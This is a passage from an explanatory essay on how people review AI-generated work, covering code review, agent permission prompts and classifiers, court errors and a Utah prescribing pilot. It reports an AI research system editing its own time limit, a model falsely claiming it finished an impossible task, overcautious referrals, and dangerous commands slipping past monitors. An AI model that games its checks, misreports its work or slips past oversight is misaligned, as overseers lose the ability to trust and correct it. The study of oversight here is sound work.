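Zhu and colleagues also counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve it. In one such run, the agents compared rural and urban residents to estimate how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A test showed that the two groups had been diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison could not isolate its effect. Early drafts played this down, and the person refused publication. The checkpoint worked as intended, but the run produced no usable paper. In the main experiment, the method met the experts' standard in 65 of the 100 runs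 with checkpoints and 31 of those without. These figures are a better guide to how much good research each arrangement produced. They also imply that at least 19 runs with a poor method did not count as failures, presumably because a person stopped them.

The experts weren't supposed to know which arrangement they were judging, but a record that ended in a human refusal would have given it away. Nobody measured how long the people at the checkpoints spent or how many flaws they missed, so the experiment has no detection rate. The experiment supports the idea that a few well-placed decisions can prevent many bad papers, but it doesn't show how many agents one person could supervise. A person supervising ten agents that worked continuously would face up to 30 decisions every 25 minutes.

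### Proofs that nobody has to read

For some work, a computer can do the checking. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in enough detail that a small program, the kernel, can test whether every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. The kernel checks every line the same way, however long the proof is or however persuasive the argument sounds.

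In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long in the language Lean, and one person reading a line every ten seconds would need more than 23 years of full-time work to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Anthropic also reports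 that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on one line, except for a known set at the negative even numbers. A reader must check that the file defines the function correctly and excludes only the known set. Small conventions can matter. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a carelessly written statement can be true for a reason its author never intended. The reader must also check that the proof adds no axioms that assume the result.

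Stating what must be proved is quick for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have long agreed on what it says and can write it in a few lines. A billing system has no such statement, so someone would have to write down every rule about discounts, refunds and taxes. A proof would then show only that the software follows those rules, including any mistaken rule that charges a customer twice.

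A formal check can replace reading the work itself only in the first two rows of this table.

| Work | What a computer can check | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in a formal language | Every step | The statement, definitions and axioms |
| Software with a complete formal specification | That the software meets the specification | That the specification describes what users need |
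| Ordinary software | The cases that the tests cover | Everything else |
| Statistical analysis | That the code reproduces the reported numbers | The question, method and interpretation |
| Summary of a medical record | That quotations match the record | Omissions and wrong inferences |
| Treatment plan | Fixed rules, such as a maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys | Whether the plan suits the patient |

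No formal statement can settle in advance what people want. In an online discussion of the DeepMind work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that an AI system's action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it, even after careful thought. A commenter replied that an AI system able to predict a human committee's verdict would make the committee unnecessary. Bridgers answered that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and keep checking because values change.

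## Records of review where AI is already at work

Outside formal mathematics, somebody usually still has to read what an AI system produces. Software companies and courts already depend on this kind of review, and they keep records of it, such as code histories, approval logs and judges' letters. These records cover far more work than any experiment, and the work is real. But hardly any of them list the errors the work contained, so we can learn more from them about how people review than about how well they do it.

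### How much code there is to read

*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) describes the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Over the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

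Suppose that in 2024 a reviewer spent 15 minutes on a 100-line change, or nine seconds per line. If reviewers now spend the same total time on 45 times as much code, they have a fifth of a second per line, or 20 seconds for a change of that size.

However, engineers who no longer write much code have more time to read it. One who used to review for one hour a day and write for five could now review for six. Each line would then get 1.2 seconds, or 13% of the old time. In Lijo's search model, a reviewer who caught 60% of errors at the old pace would catch about 11.5% at the new pace.

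The factor of 45 is hard to interpret. Montoro notes that Anthropic does not define a contribution or explain how much of the code goes into use without human editing. Anthropic's earlier figure, for the second quarter, was eight times the 2024 level. Output may have risen sharply over the summer, but the two figures also measure different things. The earlier one was for code merged by a typical engineer, while the later one is an average of code contributed, which a few people running many agents could raise a great deal. With eight times as much code, the engineer who reviews for six hours could give each line 75% of the time it used to get, and the model's detection rate would be 50%.

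Useful output has probably grown less than the amount of code. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that output had roughly quadrupled, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L the time that a proper review of one item takes, and C the reviewing time available. If the load V × L grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the point at which it exceeds capacity by 2.6 years. Growth of 45 times in a little over two years means that the load doubles every four or five months, so doubling the number of reviewers would buy only that much time. Naito's argument is about patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A software company can also decide to merge less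 code.

Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### What happens to AI-written changes

In software projects that merge some changes without review, AI agents' changes skip review more often than people's do, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The rate for agents was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people, it was between 8% and 14%, whatever the type of change.

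The researchers think that projects choose which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. Skipping review is reasonable for refactoring but seems unwise for tests, since reviewers rely on tests to find faults in everything else. However, the share of agent changes merged without review fell over the period. The researchers identified agents by their accounts, so they would have counted code that an AI wrote and a person submitted as human.

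When people do review AI-written code, the discussion tends to be slightly longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, changes by four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human changes, but the overall difference was too small to matter much.

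More comments could mean that reviewers read more closely or that the code had more problems. They may also come from software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that automated agents did a substantial part of the review of AI-written changes. The people involved often steered the agent that wrote the code instead of reviewing the code independently.

Records of how long decisions took are just as ambiguous. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 changes by five coding agents. For changes by OpenAI's agent, Codex, the median time to a decision was under an hour, and projects merged 83% of them. For GitHub's Copilot, the median was 13 hours, and projects merged 43%. A decision within an hour could mean that nobody read the code, or that the person who requested the change had watched the agent write it. When a decision took 13 hours, the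 change may have sat unopened for nearly all of that time.

*Who Approved This?* (2026) studied approvals at a financial technology startup. The company's records could not show whether engineers read every changed line of agents' work, or whether they could tell when an agent had prepared a change that a colleague submitted, so the researchers asked two of the engineers.

### An AI reviewer on every change

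An AI system reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that, unlike the earlier CriticGPT, the system can open the rest of the code and run programs. When the system comments on a change, the change's author revises the code 52.7% of the time.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that is often wrong. They want it to comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

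P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five, a comment is worth making only if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. A team therefore can't assume that code without comments is correct, because the reviewer may have had a suspicion that fell below the threshold.

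Checking can take much longer than ten minutes. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described AI comments on her own code that she at first thought were wrong. It took her an hour of digging to find that the AI was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the AI reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

The reviewer and the code-writing agent are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, and there are some signs that they do. Authors acted on 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code, and cutting its computing budget reduced its performance more on AI-written code. The bugs in the two groups may have differed in difficulty,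 and Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The test also used only bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it left out any that the earlier version had missed.

OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, which suggests that the AI reviewer catches errors people would have missed. Trębacz also reported that some engineers had begun to treat its approval as proof that code was safe to use. If they check less carefully as a result, a team could lose some of what it gained. For example, if people catch 60% of errors, adding an AI that catches half of what they miss would cut the share that escapes from 40% to 20%. But if people then catch only 20%, and the AI still catches half of the rest, 40% would escape again.

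### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command that could delete files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. An automated reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99% of the requests it gets, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. But it refused 90% of the invented test cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

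Anthropic tested human attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if approving becomes a habit, and developers who use an agent all day see far more than 50 requests. People might be more careful with their own files than in a test, where they have nothing to lose, but some developers have stopped looking at requests individually. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without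 approval. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier check each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the comparison omits how many harmless commands the classifier and the testers each blocked. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

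### Complacency or a better use of attention

Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in more than 40%. New users interrupt 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupt about 9%. A turn is the work an agent does between two instructions.

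Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The high rejection rate for plans supports this view. A plan is short and comes before the work, and the user often knows better than the agent what the result should be. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An engineer who studies the plan for the billing software and skips the request to list a folder's contents is probably using their time well.

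The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching closely. People who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they turn off the requests they have to interrupt it, so part of the rise may be the same objections made in a different way. In Anthropic's analysis, 32% of interruptions were to provide missing context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. People who disliked the agent's work may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

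Users also have a lot to check. In sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Experts are best able to check the work, but their sessions also produced the most output, about 3,200 words per instruction compared with 600 for novices.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works only while the user can still undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same rate applied to coding sessions, an agent taking ten actions per instruction would take an irreversible one, usually harmless, every 12 or 13 instructions on average.

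The shift therefore looks sensible for reversible actions and risky for irreversible ones. But the tester study gives little reason to go back to requiring approval for every action, since people who had to do this missed most of the dangerous ones.

### Faulty orders and invented cases

In October 2025, two US federal judges explained in letters to Senator Charles Grassley how AI-generated errors had got into their orders. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case, and Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion with invented quotations and misdescribed cases. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft Judge Henry Wingate's order about a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

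Both judges wrote that the court had released a draft before it went through the normal checks, so by their account review never happened. This is plausible, because invented quotations are easy to catch by looking them up. But a judge also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since the alternative is that somebody checked the order and missed the errors. Neals added that the intern had broken his rule against using AI for such work. Such a ban can leave the reviewer unaware that a draft needs extra checking.

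In response, Wingate required that a second clerk review every draft and that staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. The printing may help more, because anyone who looks for an invented case to print will find that it doesn't exist.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known law-firm case, a lawyer read a filing before signing it but missed several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, had used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a claim against an airline. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca told the judge that he had read it for flow and grammar. He had not looked up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

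Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, mostly citations. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries, and it has grown since. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, so no professional had reviewed them.

Courts have an advantage over most workplaces in catching errors, because the parties' lawyers have a strong incentive to look for them. Lawyers for one of the parties spotted the problem in the two judges' cases and in *Mata*. The engineer who approves a change to the billing software has no opponent who would benefit from finding a fault in it.

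### Critics of nominal review

Some critics argue that organisations put people in charge of AI output without giving them a realistic chance of catching its errors. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh (July 2026, from the research institute Data & Society), lists four things that a supervisor of AI agents needs: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time. The ability to pause a system is of little use if the supervisor can't tell when to pause it.

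Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only the finished results would not have known. Passi and Singh warn that such users become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. They want organisations to give overseers enough time, training and authority to act. They did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, where they could learn how failures stay hidden but not how common they are elsewhere.

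*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, describes a specialist who considers a lump in a patient's thyroid harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the specialist accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it takes extra explanation and paperwork, and the specialist could be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Even a doctor without automation bias therefore has a reason to accept the AI's view. Better training would not remove that reason, but a hospital could reduce it by requiring the same justification for accepting the AI's view as for rejecting it.

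Companies that use these systems reply that human review is only one layer of protection. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's code reviewer as another layer, alongside tests and monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. They illustrate this approach with 10,000 agent actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage an agent can do. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of those, and only the other three reached a person.

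A person can think properly about three requests but is unlikely to do so for 720. This answers part of the criticism, because the user no longer has to catch everything. But the user never sees the 713 actions that the automated reviewer approved. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the automated reviewer does not guarantee security and would not stop a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions.

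Layers also help less when they miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). The commands that got past the classifier apparently tended to get past people too. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A layer such as a sandbox or a backup can limit the damage even if nobody recognises the command as dangerous.

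### Errors that leave no record

Naito points out that organisations learn only from the errors they detect. As volume grows and reviewers have less time for each item, far more errors can escape while the number found stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors present (5%) | 50 | 500 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 6% |
| Errors found | 30 | 30 |
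| Errors found per 100 changes | 3 | 0.3 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 470 |

A manager would see 30 errors in each period. Because the number found per 100 changes has fallen by 90%, the manager might even conclude that the author has improved and needs less review.

OpenAI's finding about fewer follow-up fixes is useful because later bug reports can reveal errors that escaped review, if somebody eventually notices them. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Neither figure includes harm in unflagged sessions, and the two groups of users may have given their agents different work.

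Invented references are an exception, because anyone can check later whether a source exists. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers that passed peer review in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. References are among the easiest things in a paper to check, and nobody has a comparable count of the faults that are harder to see.

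## How far findings about trainees apply to AI

An attending physician usually knows more medicine than the resident and still misses many of the resident's mistakes. That suggests people will do even worse at checking AI. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Supervisors miss many errors by trainees who know less than they do.
2. AI systems work faster than trainees and often know more than their reviewers.
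3. Reviewers will therefore miss a larger share of the errors in AI work.
4. AI work will therefore do more harm after review than trainees' work does.

Strong evidence shows that supervisors miss trainees' errors, although the share they miss varies greatly between tasks. AI systems know more than their reviewers in many fields, but not all. Experts rejected both papers written by the research agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

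Reviewers may plausibly miss a larger share of errors in AI work than in trainees' work. Supervisors missed trainees' errors mostly because they were short of time, relied on a summary or expected to find nothing wrong, and seldom because they lacked knowledge. The same can happen with AI, and reviewers may also know too little to check its work. But a company could give its reviewers more time or better tools. Nobody seems to have given the same reviewers AI and human work with known errors and compared how well they check each.

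### When the author makes fewer errors

AI work may do no more harm than a trainee's even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors, because a more capable author makes fewer errors. Suppose 4% of a resident's treatment plans are still wrong after review. An AI system that gets 2% of plans wrong does less harm even if its reviewer catches none of them, unless its errors are at least twice as harmful on average.

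This per-patient comparison suits a hospital, which admits about the same number of patients whoever writes the plans. Comparing per item works less well for software, because companies produce much more code when it takes less work to write.

However, somebody has to establish that the AI system's error rate is 2%, and counting reviewers' objections can't do that. The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. One resident's mistaken belief about a drug affects that resident's patients, while the same error in a model could affect patients in every hospital that uses it.

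Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, in which someone (the principal) pays an agent but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. According to Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the principal's losses are still modest. Hanson doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable people running the kingdom.

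But most of these models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, so the research hardly covers the case that matters here. Hanson agrees that agents are harder to manage when they have hidden information or can act unseen, and an AI system that produces more than anyone can read creates both problems. The young monarch also has some protection even without understanding the advice, because rival advisers can expose each other and an empty treasury is easy to notice.

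### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to find

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives five reasons to expect that reviewers will find errors harder to spot in research done by AI than in research done by humans. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper is about a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. That research would end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

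Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work consists of judgements that have no clear standard of correctness and that people tend to get wrong. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so each of the five reasons needs its own evidence.

Wen and colleagues' experiment with small models suggests that training on human approval tends to leave in place the errors people overlook. Medical residents adapt to their supervisors' objections too, but they also learn from patients who fail to recover. Researchers could test whether the effect holds for current systems by repeating the experiment with a large model and giving the evaluators enough time to check its answers properly.

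AI systems may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py. The model being tested could see the name and behave well. A reviewer checking the statistics might never think of the file name. Residents' mistakes are more familiar to their supervisors, who had a similar education and probably once made some of the same mistakes.

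But unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to catch. Reviewers are bad at noticing errors they would have made themselves, and an AI system that makes different errors would share fewer of their blind spots. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by collecting real errors by people and by AI on the same tasks, hiding who made them, and seeing which ones reviewers catch.

The outputs of AI systems are also likely to share errors. Suppose ten research papers each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption and mislead only when it is false, the chance is 10%. Residents who learned from the same teachers share some mistakes too, but AI systems may share many more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies'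 models on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. The choice of questions may explain part of the gap, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are much simpler than research. Still, there is more direct evidence for correlated errors than for most of the other reasons.

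Human reviewers may face a large volume of AI work, much as one attending physician may cover many residents. Bowkis and colleagues write that a conclusion based on a huge number of papers may depend on links between them that nobody has noticed. A company could measure part of the effect of volume on error detection by randomly giving some reviewers twice as many AI-written items as others, with the same proportion of planted errors.

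An AI system might also produce arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use concepts that no human has. Trainees rarely do this. A young surgeon may know a technique that the attending surgeon has never used, but the attending surgeon could learn it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods of oversight on questions that experts can answer and the reviewers can't, or on finished research that is too recent for the AI to have seen. Both have known answers, so researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors. But some human already understands those answers, so the tests can't measure how well oversight works when nobody understands the answer.

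Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with scalable oversight methods that split hard work into parts people can judge. Some parts will still need judgements on which experts disagree, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to the next. The answers for the parts are also probabilities that depend on each other, and existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine them. Splitting the work can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

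### What is easier with AI than with trainees

Hospitals have no recording of most conversations between residents and patients, but they can store everything an AI system reads, writes and does. These records are most useful when the reviewer can compare them with the result. Transcripts helped physicians correct invented details in g-AMIE's notes, but didn't show which diagnoses were wrong. Reviewers also need time to read the records.

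A supervisor can run an AI system on the same case fifty times, but can't do this with a resident, who would remember the patient. If the answers conflict, the supervisor knows to look more closely. But answers that agree may all be wrong for the same reason, as the repeated verdicts of Google DeepMind's AI rater sometimes were.

Organisations can also plant errors in thousands of copies of AI output and measure how many their reviewers catch, without endangering a patient. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this for research, in which one team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would look for them with AI help. This could show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review, perhaps including errors that no person would have thought to plant. It would be less useful for estimating how often an agent makes such errors when nobody has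 asked it to.

Several AI systems can check the same work cheaply, but copies of one model miss the same errors, and different models miss many of the same ones. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models' answers. This overrated models less accurate than the grading model, because they got credit for mistakes it had also made. It underrated more accurate models, so a weak AI reviewer may reject good work by a stronger author.

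Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a rival, although the smaller model had scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the rival 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. However, the judges in the study relied only on their own knowledge. An AI reviewer that runs the code or looks up a source can catch an error it would have made itself.

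### Asking for help

*'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) describes medical trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. But in *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, 19% of trainees thought asking lowered patients' opinion of their competence, while 25% thought asking raised it. An AI system has no career to protect, and its developer can adjust how readily it refers a case to a person.

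In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest.

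The physicians judged that about 26 of every 100 requests needed a closer look, and the system had asked for help with 19 of those. With the other seven, it was like a resident who never thinks of the patient's kidneys, and a willingness to ask doesn't help with a problem that goes unnoticed. The figures are uncertain because the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own and the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review.

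Training can also make an AI system hide its failures, as a proud trainee might. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 received an impossible coding task and, in 29% of samples, falsely reported that it had finished. A supervisor who relies on such a system to ask for help will sometimes get a false report of success instead.

### Trust earned one task at a time

*How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care* explains that medical educators use "entrustment" to mean a supervisor's decision to transfer responsibility for a task to a trainee. A supervisor might let a resident treat pneumonia alone but not heart failure. In *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, 20 fairly new supervisors said that trust develops as they repeatedly observe a trainee's competence.

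Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues (2017), in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, wrote that little was known about how supervisors decide whether to trust a trainee with a task. The decision depends partly on how readily the supervisor trusts people in general, according to *Beyond the Numbers*.

Utah's pilot applies a more formal version of entrustment to AI. In the first phase, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request. According to Fortune (2026), after a doctor has reviewed the first 250 renewals in a category of medicines, the AI can handle that category on its own, and the company will check a random 10% of later cases. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends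 a similar approach for clinical AI in general, in which a system would begin by only flagging problems and get more authority as evidence of its reliability accumulated.

If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1.2%, but only if they would have caught every error. If they would have caught half, the limit rises to about 2.4%. A hospital that entrusts work to AI on this basis therefore needs to know how often its doctors catch errors, especially since people tend to miss rare errors in repetitive work like approving routine renewals.

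Utah's Medical Licensing Board has asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that a renewal requires a doctor to reconsider doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state has nevertheless approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

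Trust in an AI model may not carry over from one month to the next as trust in a resident does, because a company can replace the model overnight. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned that companies may make major changes to a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah could restart the count of 250 after every update, but a company that updated its system often might then never leave the first phase.

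In one respect, AI is easier to supervise closely than trainees are. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* (Mookerjee, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that excessive control makes residents doubt themselves and prevents them from learning to work independently. Hospitals therefore accept some risk to produce capable doctors. An AI system doesn't need independence to mature, so a hospital can keep checking all its work for as long as it has enough reviewers.

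### Who answers for a mistake

Residents have a reason to check a dose again because carelessness that harms a patient may lead to a lawsuit and end their career. An AI system faces no such consequences, so the law has to press the company behind it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves the legal remedies of patients harmed by the system and requires the company to report each month how often physicians agree with its AI. Fortune reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance covering the AI. But Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

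In November 2026 Utah published a draft law that would make such companies liable as health care providers, with no protection from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). For review to count as meaningful under the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A doctor who approved a hundred renewals with one click would presumably not meet that standard.

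Liability gives a company a reason to look for errors before patients discover them. That reason is weaker for errors that patients never discover or can't trace to the AI.

### Who will review if juniors no longer do the work

Residents become attending physicians and junior engineers become code reviewers, and both learn partly from routine work. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that tasks such as writing notes, entering orders and reviewing results help to develop clinical reasoning, and are also the easiest to hand over to AI. A hospital that hands over these tasks may get better notes now, but its residents may be worse at reviewing work when they become attending physicians.

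The loss of reviewers who have done the work without AI would be slow and hard to notice. Suppose all of a hospital's reviewers start with that experience, but 5% of those who have it leave each year and their replacements lack it. After ten years, about 40% of the reviewers would lack it, and the hospital could mistake a drop in reviewers' objections for an improvement in the AI.

The evidence that people must do a job to review it well is indirect and mixed. Experience seems to have helped the researchers who rejected the AI-written papers and the nurses in the larger simulation of double checks, but it did not reliably help the developers who searched a web application for security holes.

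Juniors could also learn by examining AI work. *AI as Teammate* recommends that supervisors ask trainees to reconstruct the reasoning behind an AI's output and explain how it could be wrong. But trainees tend to overestimate their own competence, especially early on, and after reading a clear explanation they may think they could have produced it themselves. It might be safer for residents to write their own plan for some patients before they see the AI's. This takes time, and the benefit may go to whichever hospital employs them ten years later, so each hospital has a reason to leave the training to others.

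### Supervising experts without reading their work

Organisations have long supervised people who know more than their managers. A hospital director may know nothing about brain surgery and still employ brain surgeons. In *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu argues that the methods organisations use for this also suit AI. They include management hierarchies, peer review, red-team exercises (trying to make something fail) and retrospectives (reviewing what went wrong). Managers also learn enough from these methods to ask better questions, though not to become experts.

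The methods differ in how much of the work somebody has to read.

| Method | Who reads the work | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Another expert | Too few experts for the volume, and AI peers share blind spots |
| Management hierarchy | A junior manager, while senior managers read summaries | A fluent summary can hide poor work |
| Red-team exercise | Nobody has to read all of it | The testers must recognise a failure when they cause one |
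| Retrospective | Nobody, until something goes wrong | The failure must be visible, and the organisation must survive it |
| Track record | Nobody | A new model has no track record |

Peer review and hierarchies depend on somebody reading the work, so time and attention limit them as they do any other review. In a hierarchy, senior people also have to estimate how many errors their subordinates have caught, and the audit partners whom Messier and colleagues tested overestimated this.

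Supervisors who use red teams, retrospectives and track records judge work by its results, so they can keep up with a fast author much more easily. A hospital director can count how many of each surgeon's patients have complications. A software company can test a new billing system on a few customers and wait for complaints.

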